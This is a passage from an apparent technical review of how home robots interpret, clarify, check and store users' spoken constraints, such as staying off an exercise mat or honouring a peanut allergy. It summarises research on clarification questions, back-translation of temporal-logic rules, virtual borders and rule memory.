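The interim rule also makes the question less urgent. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the user's rule covers the doormat, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. Driving over the doormat has an expected penalty of 6, so the robot should ask before doing that. Avoiding the doormat has an expected penalty of only 0.7 a day, so the robot can avoid it and ask at the end of the workout. It shouldn't wait much longer, because the expected penalty for needless avoidance would reach 21 after a month.

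Obeying every possible reading of an instruction can leave the robot stuck. For example, "stay off the rug" might include a 70-centimetre-wide runner in a hall one metre wide. The floor beside the runner is at most 30 centimetres wide, so a robot 35 centimetres wide that avoids the runner cannot get from the bedroom to its charger. A robot already standing on one mat that might be off limits may have to cross another to leave it.

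Two readings of a command can also contradict each other. "Don't leave the baby's room" means the robot must stay, while "Don't! Leave the baby's room" means it must go. Speech recognition may miss the pause that distinguishes them, and no movement satisfies both.

In these cases the robot has to ask immediately, even if the user is busy. While it waits, it should usually stand still, unless it is blocking a doorway that someone needs. If nobody answers and it has to move, it could disregard whichever interpretation of the instruction would lead to the least expected harm. For example, a 25% chance of dirtying a doormat, with the harm rated at 2, gives an expected harm of 0.5, whereas a 65% chance of driving into someone's exercise space, with the harm rated at 20, gives 13. The robot should cross the doormat and tell the user that it did.

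### Questions that are easy to answer

A question can be precise and still be hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, developed a way to choose questions for a robot that has to find one of several similar objects. A VLM lists the colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations of each candidate. The software then calculates how much uncertainty a question about each attribute $a$ would remove:

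$$IG(a) = H(C) - H(C \mid a)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidate objects, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely rugs have an entropy of two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Asking about colour removes both bits if all four rugs have different colours, but asking about size removes only one if two are large and two are small.

When several attributes are equally informative, the software picks the one that people find easiest to remember. Terashima and colleagues based this choice on a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object and then ranked its features from memory. Text and colour generally came near the top, and size came last in every category.

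In a test with 120 photographed scenes, the method produced questions such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" A vision-language model (VLM) identified the right object from people's answers in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the VLM wrote its own questions freely and 73.7% when it chose a single attribute itself. People found the method's questions easiest to answer, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. But they could see the photograph, unlike someone lying on a mat, and the test covered only one question per scene.

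The method would not help with the heirloom rug and its cheap copy, because they share every visible attribute and $IG(a)$ is therefore always zero. The robot would have to ask about location instead, such as whether the user means the rug by the window or the one in the hall. For many prohibitions, the object is clear but the duration or purpose isn't. The robot can then ask "Just for this workout, or always?", a short question the user can answer without looking at anything.

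### Using personal history

A robot can also ask less if it knows the user's habits. PARAssist, a system by Aliasghari and Nejat, learns which tasks a person prefers to hand over and turns a vague request into a short list of suggestions. They tested it with the request "help me with the laundry" and three histories, in which the user had asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. At least one of the top two suggestions suited both the laundry and the user's habits in 9 of 10 trials for reaching, and in all 10 trials each for bending and lifting.

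When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the learned preferences, neither suggestion matched the user's habit in seven of the ten trials about reaching and six of the ten about lifting. PARAssist leaves the final choice to the user, so the learned preferences mainly make the question shorter and easier to answer.

Producing the suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average. With less reasoning it took 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell to 8, 10 and 7. A user might wait a minute for help with the laundry, but the robot cannot take that long to work out what a constraint means unless it obeys every plausible reading in the meantime.

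The robot should use the user's habits only to choose which interpretation of a constraint to ask about first. It should keep obeying the other interpretations until the user answers, because a wrong guess about a mat can do more harm than an unwanted offer of help with the laundry. Aliasghari and Nejat also have not yet done a user study, and their method requires the robot to watch and listen to people for days.

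### When an answer would not be enough

Sometimes the robot understands what the user wants but doesn't know how to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a method that distinguishes this problem from ambiguity. A learned policy proposes ten movements for a robot arm, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a VLM describes the outcomes. The VLM then scores how well each distinct outcome fits the instruction, with "none of these" as an extra option.

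The robot uses a conformal threshold to determine which options remain. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks. If only "none of these" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

One of their instructions depends on a personal fact: to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all the proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole, a VLM tends to approve them confidently and overlook left-handed users. Yuan and colleagues correct this by having the VLM first list the possible intentions $\theta$ and their probabilities, then score each option $y$ under each intention:

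$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

If every movement ends on the right and the model gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of these" should score about 10% instead of almost zero. Asking the VLM to reason step by step worked less well. It classified nearly every case as ambiguous, and with some settings the robot asked a question almost every time.

With the new scores, clarification raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version. People also had to intervene less. When the arm sorted cups, they intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several trained policies disagreed. In a task with a table leg, the corresponding rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. The improvement over human monitoring was small in the second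 task, but the new method didn't require anyone to watch the robot.

A robot may interpret a personal constraint correctly and still have no way to do the task within it. For example, a resident may tell a caregiving robot not to put any weight on their left shoulder, but every washing movement the robot has learned may do so. Asking what the resident meant would only annoy them. The robot should say that it can't wash them under that rule, then ask a carer to show it another way or leave the task to someone else.

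### How people react to being asked

Much of the burden of a question depends on when the robot asks it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at natural breaks. When interrupted mid-task, people worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety.

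A home robot's questions may be different when they concern something the person is already holding. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home while teaching a robot facts such as who owns a cup. In one version, people decided what to tell the robot. In the others, the robot asked questions either after the task or during it, using smart glasses to see what the person was handling.

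Some participants said that questions during the task interrupted what they were doing, but 11 of the 18 preferred them, partly because they could answer while the object and the situation were still in front of them. Others wanted to finish before answering, so a single setting will not suit everyone in a household.

People found keeping track of what the robot had not yet learned more burdensome when they had to decide what to teach than when the robot asked questions, although overall workload did not differ significantly between the three versions. Someone setting household rules for a robot that doesn't ask questions has the same problem, because they have to guess which rules it is uncertain about.

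Hu and colleagues asked about belongings and habits. A short tidying session can't show how people would feel after months of questions. Tidying also leaves a person free to talk, but someone doing sit-ups may be out of breath. For the mat instruction, the robot could stay off every mat the user might mean, wait until the user stands up and reaches for a towel, and then ask whether the rule was only for the workout.

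## Checking that the robot has understood

A robot that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confident but wrong. Calibration reduces this problem but does not remove it, as ConformalNL2LTL's results on unfamiliar kinds of instruction showed. A prohibition stored wrongly is also hard to notice. If the robot has misunderstood the mat rule, the person sees nothing unusual until the robot drives onto the mat, perhaps weeks later.

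The user therefore needs a way to check that the robot has understood the rule before the robot breaks it. Three things can be wrong, and each needs its own check.

| What should match | Possible error with the mat | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| The specification and the user's words | The rule ends as soon as the person gets up for a drink | A sentence made from the stored rule |
| The region and the specification | The robot has marked the doormat, or half the room | An outline on a map or on the floor |
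| The behaviour and both of these | The robot turns too late, or doesn't recognise sit-ups as exercise | A simulated or real run |

### Turning the stored rule back into words

A confirmation such as "OK, I'll keep off the mat while you're exercising" shows only that the robot heard correctly, because software can produce that sentence from the transcript alone, before it has written any formula. Back-translation produces the confirmation from the formula instead.

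In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) use a language model to translate the user's sentence into signal temporal logic, and a separate component to describe the resulting formula in ordinary English. The user either accepts the description or says what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again, up to ten times. The component that writes the description receives only the formula. If it also had the user's sentence, it might repeat the user's own words and hide an error in the formula.

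One of their examples is a projector room's blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, first wrote

$$F_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$$

The description read that the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replied that being closed at one instant was not enough, and the model changed the operator:

$$G_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$$

The same method would expose the misplaced negation in the mat rule. An accurate description of ¬G(exercising → on_mat) would read "at some moment during some workout, I will be off the mat", which nobody would accept.

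Ye and Yin tested the loop on 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. A panel of language models took the user's place and decided whether to accept each description.

| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
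| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |

An accepted formula can still be wrong, so experts audited 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629. The best model's true accuracy is therefore probably closer to 98% than 99%. That is still a large improvement, and it took about one correction for every five requirements. A third of the requirements came from cases chosen because they had a faulty translation or lacked information, so the error rates do not measure how often ordinary instructions go wrong.

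Specific corrections helped much more than a plain "that's wrong, try again". On a smaller set of requirements, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections and 89.9% with the plain message. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76% and 50%.

The loop can also fail when the user gives correct feedback. In one case, a robot had to stay still in a room for 15 minutes, pick up food within the next five minutes, deliver it within two minutes of pickup and keep below 2 m/s throughout. Qwen2.5-3B's first formula required the robot to be still only at some moment in the first 15 seconds and left out the other three requirements. The user could see every omission in the description and restated all four requirements. By the fourth round the model had corrected the requirement to stay still, but it then repeated the same formula until the tenth round and never added the other three.

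A home robot in this position has to say plainly that it has not stored the rule, because after nine corrections a tired user could easily assume that the last one worked. Stating the four requirements one at a time might have helped, since each would need only a short formula.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who tried 40 requirements with each of seven models. With the four stronger models, participants accepted a description in 154 of 160 sessions and wrote 102 corrections. These results show that people can use the loop without reading formulas, but we don't know how often they accepted a wrong rule, because the experts audited only the formulas that the language models had accepted.

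### Clarifying the sentence first

In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) involve the user before translating a requirement. Their software checks the requirement for two kinds of defect. A vague requirement lacks information, such as a time limit, a number or part of a condition. An ambiguous one is complete but has more than one plausible meaning. By this distinction, "don't go near the cot" is vague, and "stay off the rug" is ambiguous in a home with two rugs.

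If a requirement is vague, the software asks the user for the missing detail. If it is ambiguous, the software has a language model write several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, and uses their differences from the original sentence to decide what to ask. It then rewrites the requirement with the user's answer and checks it again. It sends the requirement to the translator only when no defects remain.

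After clarification, 91.5% to 98.4% of the defective requirements led to correct formulas, depending on the benchmark and the type of defect. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the same two stages from a general prompt, the range was 61.1% to 82.4%. But the ten people who answered the questions all had at least three years' experience writing and reading signal temporal logic. A resident might not know how to answer a question about when an interval starts.

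Clarification also can't catch a mistake that the translator makes afterwards, as the paper's own worked example shows. The requirement is that if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal $x_2$ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The user explains that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

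This formula starts the 30 seconds at time zero, before $x_1$ can have triggered anything. It also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5. The user answered both questions properly and still got the wrong rule, and a description of the final formula would have revealed the error. Ye and Yin make the same criticism of clarification in general. The two methods complement each other because clarification supplies facts missing from the sentence and back-translation shows how the translator used them.

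An older system, DialogueSTL, shows how a question can itself introduce an error. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, combined a sentence with a few demonstrations and questions about missing details. For the instruction "Always don't hit into walls", the user gave one good and one bad demonstration. The system then asked for how many seconds the constraint should hold, and the user answered 1,000:

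$$G_{[0,1000]}(\neg\text{at\_wall})$$

The instruction said "always", but the expected formula included a time limit of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The system found this formula for 80% of the instruction's paraphrases. The "user" in these trials was a program that had been given the right answers. A real person asked for a number of seconds would probably name one, even if they meant forever, and would have no reason to expect the robot to stop avoiding the walls later. They would have noticed the problem if the robot had told them, "For the next 1,000 seconds, I will not touch the walls."

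### How well people judge a rule by reading it

Back-translation relies on people noticing when a written rule is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found that people are often bad at this. They tested 62 adults, 49 with little familiarity with formal methods and 13 who knew them well. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a rule for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game, some plan that obeyed it could lose, or no plan could obey it.

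The rules appeared in three formats:

- the raw formula
- English text, with each statement on its own line and nested parts indented
- a decision tree

Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the rules were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could have expected 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate, although their accuracy varied a lot.

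Participants tended to make the more dangerous error, which was to approve a faulty rule. They usually recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and those who knew formal methods were highly confident in both.

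This is strong evidence against showing residents formulas. It is weaker evidence against plain-language descriptions, because participants in the game had a harder task than users in Ye and Yin's loop. They had to imagine every plan that a rule allowed, while someone who reads that the blind is closed "at some point" only has to compare that with what they meant. The English text in the game was also a symbol-by-symbol translation of the formula, with nested blocks.

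A description of the mat rule can require both kinds of judgement. "Whenever you are exercising, I will stay off the mat" is a faithful description of G(exercising → ¬on_mat), and most people would accept it. But the user has to infer from what the sentence leaves out that the robot may cross the mat while they fetch a glass of water, and participants did poorly at this kind of reasoning.

Siu and colleagues recommend offering people several rules and asking which is right, and showing example runs beside a rule. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether a single run obeyed a formula. Those participants were more accurate, but they had some training in temporal logic and only two answers to choose from. For the mat, adding "I may cross it if you get up for a drink" to the description would be better than wording the rule more carefully.

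### Seeing the forbidden area

A sentence can't show where the robot has drawn the boundary. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) studies "virtual borders", which keep a robot away from places such as carpets and bathrooms but are invisible to residents. Each border consists of a line or polygon on the floor, a point that indicates which side is restricted, and a value for how strongly it is restricted. A display therefore has to shade the forbidden side, because an outline alone around a mat could mean either that the robot must stay out or that it must stay in.

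The easiest display to provide is the map in the robot's app. It would make a large error obvious, such as the region for "exercise station" that covered four times the intended area. Small errors are harder to see. Sprute and colleagues report that borders sketched on a map often miss the intended place because people struggle to match points on the map with points in the room. Anyone checking a border on the map would have the same difficulty. If the map had 20-centimetre squares like CORE's, a 60-centimetre-wide mat would be only three squares across.

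Augmented reality avoids this by drawing the border over a live camera view of the room. In *Virtual Borders* (2017), users marked off a carpet area this way as accurately as with earlier methods, and faster. *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* compared an augmented-reality tablet with visual markers, a laser pointer and an on-screen interface. The tablet had the best overall results, and the 25 participants rated it highest. Sprute also found in his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in Traditional and Smart Home Environments* (2020), that augmented reality did better than sketching on a map by most of his criteria.

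In all these studies, people drew the borders themselves, so they already knew where the borders should be. Checking a border that a robot has inferred from a sentence may be harder, because it is easy to approve an outline that looks plausible. The tablet in the comparison also had a depth camera, which many phones lack.

A robot's own lights and beeps can't convey a shape. Sprute and colleagues added a smart display, a smart speaker and fixed cameras to their laser-pointer method, and people finished faster and had a better experience than with the robot alone. The robot could also project the outline onto the floor, where someone lying on the mat could see it without picking up a phone. Projection would also reveal errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the map in the app still looks right, but the projected outline would be 20 centimetres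 out of line with the mat.

None of these displays shows how long a rule lasts. The outline of the mat looks the same whether the rule applies for one workout or permanently, so it needs a caption such as "until you say you've finished".

### Testing the rule with a few cases

A user can also check a rule by asking what the robot would do in particular situations. Gavran, Boldt and colleagues (2018), in *Precise but Natural Specifications for Robot Tasks*, built an interface that runs the robot's plan on screen as soon as the user describes a task, so the user can spot a wrong interpretation. But each run tests only one situation, so a run during a workout can't show whether the robot will ever return to the mat.

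The choice of situations therefore matters. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the smallest set of questions that separates robots which share a person's values from robots which don't, and compared it to a driving test. They assume that a robot scores each route by adding up weighted features, such as time taken and water crossed. If $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$ are the feature totals of two routes and the person prefers $A$, a robot with weights $w$ passes the question when

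$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) > 0$$

Each question rules out some of the possible weights. In a small grid world with an island, two questions were enough to verify any robot of this kind. One tested whether it would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions.

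A pilot test with preferences from real people reached 72% accuracy, which is too low for a safety check. Brown and colleagues also explain that watching a robot's actions can never prove that its values match a person's, because the robot may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

A stored formula is easier to test than a set of hidden weights, because a program can check whether a given sequence of events breaks it. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such checks to choose what to ask the user. Their software keeps a list of formulas that fit all the answers so far, picks two, and builds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. The user says whether the sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula on the list that disagrees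 with the user.

In one example, a delivery robot must follow each pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The software presents a run with two pickups and then a delivery, and the user rejects it, which eliminates a formula that only required some later delivery. Across 36 target formulas, the software always found the right one when it compared all the candidates, up to 5.1 million. It needed an average of 6.2 questions after ten initial examples, or 2.5 when it used only events that could happen in the robot's surroundings. The answers again came from a program that never made a mistake. A resident might make one, and a single wrong answer would eliminate the correct rule.

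The mat instruction needs fewer questions because it has only a few likely readings. The rule may apply only while the person is visibly exercising, until the whole workout ends, or permanently. It may cover the mat alone or also a margin around it. Three questions separate all six combinations:

1. "If you get up for a glass of water halfway through, may I cross the mat?"
2. "When you've finished for the day and the mat is still out, may I vacuum it?"
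3. "While you're exercising, may I pass ten centimetres from the edge?"

| Reading | Water break | After the workout | Close to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| While visibly exercising, mat only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| While visibly exercising, with a margin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Until the workout ends, mat only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Until the workout ends, with a margin | No | Yes | No |
| Permanently, mat only | No | No | Yes |
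| Permanently, with a margin during workouts | No | No | No |

If the user answers "no" to vacuuming the mat after the workout, the robot can skip the question about the water break. Letting the robot cross the mat during the break but never after the workout makes little sense, and that combination of answers suggests that either the user or the robot has misunderstood the other.

The user can also ask the robot the questions. The answers should come from a program that evaluates the stored formula, not from a language model. As Alt found, a language model's answers in a chat may not match what it does on a robot. The test covers only the interpretations that someone thought of. For example, these three questions don't show what the robot will do if the person collapses.

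Some checks require the robot to move. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot learning to set a dinner table performed runs it was unsure about and asked whether they were acceptable. The rules it learned from users were close to the intended ones, with an average similarity of 0.86. A robot shouldn't test doubtful cases of a prohibition this way, because it might drive over the heirloom to find out whether that is allowed. It can instead show the case on a screen, or rehearse the mat rule at low speed beside someone who is standing up and ready to move. A rehearsal would also show whether the camera recognises exercise and whether the robot turns in time, which questions about the formula can't reveal.

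In *Asking the Right Questions*, Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes describe a method for checking a rule after something has gone wrong. If the user says "The cup was too close", the robot asks whether the problem concerns the cup and a distance, then narrows this down to a complete constraint, such as a minimum number of centimetres between the cup and a person. It adds the constraint to its planner and tries the task again. Short questions about one part at a time are easy to answer, but a successful second attempt shows only that the rule fixed that one situation.

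### When a rule makes a task impossible

A check can also reveal that the robot has understood a rule correctly but can't do its job while following it. In the earlier example of the narrow hall, a robot that must stay off the runner can't get from the bedroom to its charger. If it just stops in the bedroom doorway, the owner will probably think it is broken.

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the first robots that could explain in natural language why it couldn't carry out its instructions. The system tried to turn English instructions for a hospital assistant into a controller. If it failed, the user could talk to the robot to get a short explanation of the cause, then change the instructions.

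A short explanation matters most when the household has many rules. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) presents techniques for finding a minimal set of statements that together make a task impossible. A set of statements $K$ is a minimal core if no controller can satisfy all of $K$, but some controller can satisfy what is left after removing any one statement. A simple way to find one is to remove the statements one at a time, putting back any whose removal makes the task possible. In a home with a dozen rules, this might leave "stay off the runner" and "return to your charger", along with the width of the hall. The robot can then tell the owner "I can't reach my charger without crossing the runner", which is more useful than a list of all twelve rules.

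The robot could also highlight the blocked part of the hall on its map. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* instead uses simplified versions of a planning problem to find out why it has no solution. A model of the home containing only rooms and passages would be enough to explain the problem with the hall.

Some tasks are impossible only if other people or things behave unhelpfully. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), the software works out which events could make the robot fail and asks the user whether it may assume that they won't happen. If the user agrees, it adds the assumption and tries again to build a controller. In a home, the robot might ask, "Can I assume that nobody leaves a chair beside the runner?" This is a reasonable question about a charger, but such assumptions are riskier for the exercise mat. If the user agrees that nobody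 will roll off the mat, the robot's guarantee no longer applies when somebody does.

### Approving without reading

When a check asks the user to answer "yes", the user may do so without thinking. The closest evidence comes from Siu and colleagues, who found that people were biased towards approving invalid rules. Their participants were paid extra for each correct answer and had little else to do, so a resident who wants to get on with a workout may be even less careful. But the experiment used unfamiliar game rules, and people may be better at spotting an error in a rule about their own rug. Nobody in these studies used a robot for months, so it is unknown how carefully people would answer their fiftieth confirmation request.

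Ye and Yin simulated some of the effects of careless approval by making their automatic judge approve 10% of wrong descriptions. The share of requirements that Qwen2.5-7B appeared to get right rose to 92.0%, while the share it actually got right fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. For Qwen3.8-Max, the actual share fell by only 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy falls more with a weak translator because each failed attempt gives the user another chance to approve a mistake. If the translator is wrong ten times in a row, the chance of at least one careless approval is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

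A better translator therefore protects inattentive users as well as saving them time. It can also help to ask questions that can't be answered with a reflexive "yes", such as "Shall I stay off until you've finished, or only while you're moving?" For a peanut allergy, the robot could ask the user to pick the person who has it from a list of everyone in the home, because asking them to confirm a name it has already chosen encourages them to say yes.

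Checking every rule would make carelessness worse. The test for whether a question is worthwhile also applies to checks, with one more factor for the chance that the user catches the error:

$$p_{\text{wrong}} \times p_{\text{caught}} \times c_{\text{mistake}} > c_{\text{check}}$$

Suppose the robot stores 11% of rules wrongly, roughly the first-attempt error rate of Ye and Yin's best models, and the user catches half of the errors. If the inconvenience of a check counts as 1 and damage to the heirloom rug counts as 20, the expected damage a check prevents is 0.11 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.1, so the check is just worthwhile. For a doormat, where damage counts as 2, the result is 0.11, so the check isn't worthwhile. If constant checks about doormats made the user so inattentive that they caught only a quarter of the errors, the result for the heirloom would fall to 0.55, and that check would no longer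 be worthwhile either.

The need for checking depends on how long a rule lasts as well as how much harm a mistake could do. A mistake in a permanent rule can do damage every day, so permanent rules deserve more checking than a rule about tonight's nap. So do rules with a number that the language model invented or a condition that a camera has to recognise. If someone just says "not in here now", the robot can leave the room and say how long it will stay away, without waiting for an answer.

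The robot should use every available check for the peanut rule, at a time when the user can concentrate. For the mat rule, it can project the outline immediately, since looking at it takes the user only a second, and ask about water breaks and vacuuming after the workout.

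## Keeping, changing and lifting constraints

Once a user confirms a rule, the robot has to keep it for as long as the user wants, then drop it. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave an instruction, ran the robot for about a minute and cleared its list of rules before the next run. A household robot may have to keep a rule for years while the furniture, the residents and their wishes change.

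### Adding a rule is easier than removing one

The system by Santos and colleagues updates its failure set by taking the union of the old set and the newly detected region, so any patch of floor that enters the set stays in it. This hardly matters in a short run, but a robot that kept its set from day to day would lose access to half of a 20-square-metre living room in 100 days if false detections added 0.1 square metres a day.

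To solve this problem, a delete command would have to remove both the mat's region and the sentence "avoid the mat" from the user's commands. If the sentence remained, the detector would find the mat in the next image and put the region back.

Overlapping rules are another difficulty. If the exercise mat lies on the heirloom rug and the owner lifts the rule about the mat, subtracting the mat's region from the merged set would leave a mat-shaped hole in the rug's protection. It is safer to store each rule's region $\mathcal{F}_i$ separately and recompute the union:

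$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{base}} \cup \bigcup_{i \in A} \mathcal{F}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{\text{base}}$ contains the walls and furniture, and $A$ is the list of active rules. Removing a rule then frees only the floor that no other rule covers. Feng and colleagues store their constraints this way, so a developer could add a delete command fairly easily.

### What to do when the list is full

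Feng and colleagues limit the list to $M$ constraints but don't give a value for $M$ or explain what happens when the user adds another to a full list. Their simulated runs used only a few constraints at a time, but a family could reach a small limit within weeks.

When a user adds a rule to a full list, the robot should obey it at once, tell the user that the list is full and suggest duplicates or outdated rules to delete. If the robot refuses the new rule, it may drive onto the mat during the workout. Dropping the oldest rule would be dangerous, because a peanut allergy may be the first thing the family told the robot. Dropping the least recently used rule would be no better, since the allergy rule may go unused for months until someone buys peanuts.

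A few lines of text take up almost no memory, however, so the robot could also keep every rule and use only those that apply to the current task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, do this for a robot arm working at a table. Their Constraint Space is a library of safety rules in plain text. A small model selects the rules that fit the task and the scene, and a planner writes a plan that should follow them. A VLM, the Safety Inspector, then checks the plan. If it rejects the plan, it lists the rules that should have applied, including any that the library lacks. Once another model approves the correction, the new rules $\Delta C_t$ join the library $C_t$:

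$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \Delta C_t$$

This library also only grows, but an old rule does no harm as long as the small model leaves it out of tasks where it doesn't belong. That model was not very accurate when Wu and colleagues tested it on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from. It found 37.5% of the rules that applied, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were relevant. It chose exactly the right set in four cases. Picking the same number of rules by similarity of meaning did worse, finding 24.3% of the applicable ones.

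The Inspector can catch many of the resulting mistakes. The best version judged 97.7% of 390 test plans correctly. After three rejected plans, the robot calls a person. The whole system learned from its corrections while it worked through 50 scenes in batches of ten. People judged its plans safe and complete in 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the scenes in the five batches. One scene changes a batch's result by ten percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the system improved.

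The rules in this library come from models, but a resident's own rules shouldn't depend on such a selection step. If a task involved three personal rules and the model had an independent 37.5% chance of finding each one, it would find all three only about 5% of the time. Most homes will probably have few enough personal rules for the robot to check all of them each time.

Also, no person is naturally responsible for a rule that a model wrote. If the Inspector adds a needless rule about keeping cups away from the cat, the residents may never learn that it exists, so nobody will ask the robot to delete it.

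### Lasting rules and passing ones

In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that decides which of a user's statements to remember. It keeps a text file for each user, with sections for habits and preferences, standing prohibitions, and belongings. A planner can write to the file during a conversation, and a second language-model step looks for missing facts after the plan has finished.

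Both check whether a statement will still be true in future sessions. "Always cook two eggs from now on" goes into the file, while "no salt this time" stays in the current conversation. In one example, Bob says he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, and the robot stores only the fact about the charger. The robot replaces a stored preference if the user revises it and deletes the entry if the user retracts it.

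This test suits preferences better than safety constraints, because a temporary constraint can be as serious as a lasting one. "Don't go in, the baby's asleep" will not be true next week, so CarryOn would keep it only in the conversation. If the program restarted during the nap, the robot could lose the rule and wake the baby. A temporary constraint needs a saved record with a condition for ending it, such as a parent telling the robot that the baby is awake. The record should also include a time for the robot to ask whether the rule still applies, in case the parent forgets.

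The mat instruction could pass or fail the test, because "while I'm exercising" may mean this morning's workout or every workout. Replacing constraints is also risky. If the model gives "no peanuts" and "no shellfish" the same label, adding the shellfish constraint deletes the peanut one.

Wang and colleagues tested the robot's memory by counting how many steps of its plans were correct:

| Task | Condition | Correct steps |
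|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | Recipe in the request | 24 of 24 |
| Make a sandwich | Preference remembered after a restart | 24 of 24 |
| Make a sandwich | Preference revised in a later conversation | 20 of 24 |
| Pack for an activity | One user's habits stored | 16 of 16 |
| Pack for an activity | Two users' habits stored | 16 of 18 |
| Find food under lids | Location remembered | 12 of 12 |
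| Find food under lids | Food moved since | 9 of 12 |

The robot remembered facts perfectly but made mistakes when they changed or when it had to keep facts about two people separate. In a simulation where objects had moved, it recorded the new location and removed the old one in 153 of 176 trials. These are good results for preferences, but the samples are small. A sandwich takes three or four steps, so 24 steps make only six to eight sandwiches. The totals also don't distinguish between leaving out ham that the user now wants and serving ham to someone who has become vegetarian.

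CarryOn's best-known safety result comes from a geometric shield, which predicts where the gripper and its load will go and blocks movements that would bring them too close to an obstacle. In 900 simulated episodes, the shield cut the share with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. The share in which the robot finished its task without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%. The shield does not use the memory file, so these results are no evidence that the robot will obey a rule about peanuts.

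Stored prohibitions affect only the planner, which receives them in its prompt. In one real run, the robot lifted a lid, found meat instead of the carrot it remembered, and declined to serve the meat to a vegetarian. But no separate program, such as Safety Chip, checks the plan against the user's prohibitions.

The planner's prompt also has two instructions that make sense for preferences but could be dangerous for constraints. One lets the newest request override the stored memory for the current task, so a vegetarian can have ham for a day. Taken literally, it would let a confused man with a peanut allergy get peanut biscuits by asking for them. The other limits the planner to facts about the person making the request. If the man's daughter asks the robot to take him a snack, the planner may ignore his allergy.

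### Recording who set a rule and what can end it

Tsai and colleagues propose a stricter way to store safety rules. They argue for it in a position paper, using thought experiments, but do not test whether it works.

Tsai and colleagues observe that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a concern generated by a model may all reach the robot as language. Most models that turn language into movement have no protected way to tell these apart, and the researchers argue that putting the restriction at the top of the prompt is not enough. They want the robot to receive the task and the safety requirement through separate inputs. The safety input would specify what the robot must protect, who set the requirement and how far anyone may change it. A check outside the model would control changes. The robot could use new observations to establish that a rule applies, but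 not to rewrite the rule.

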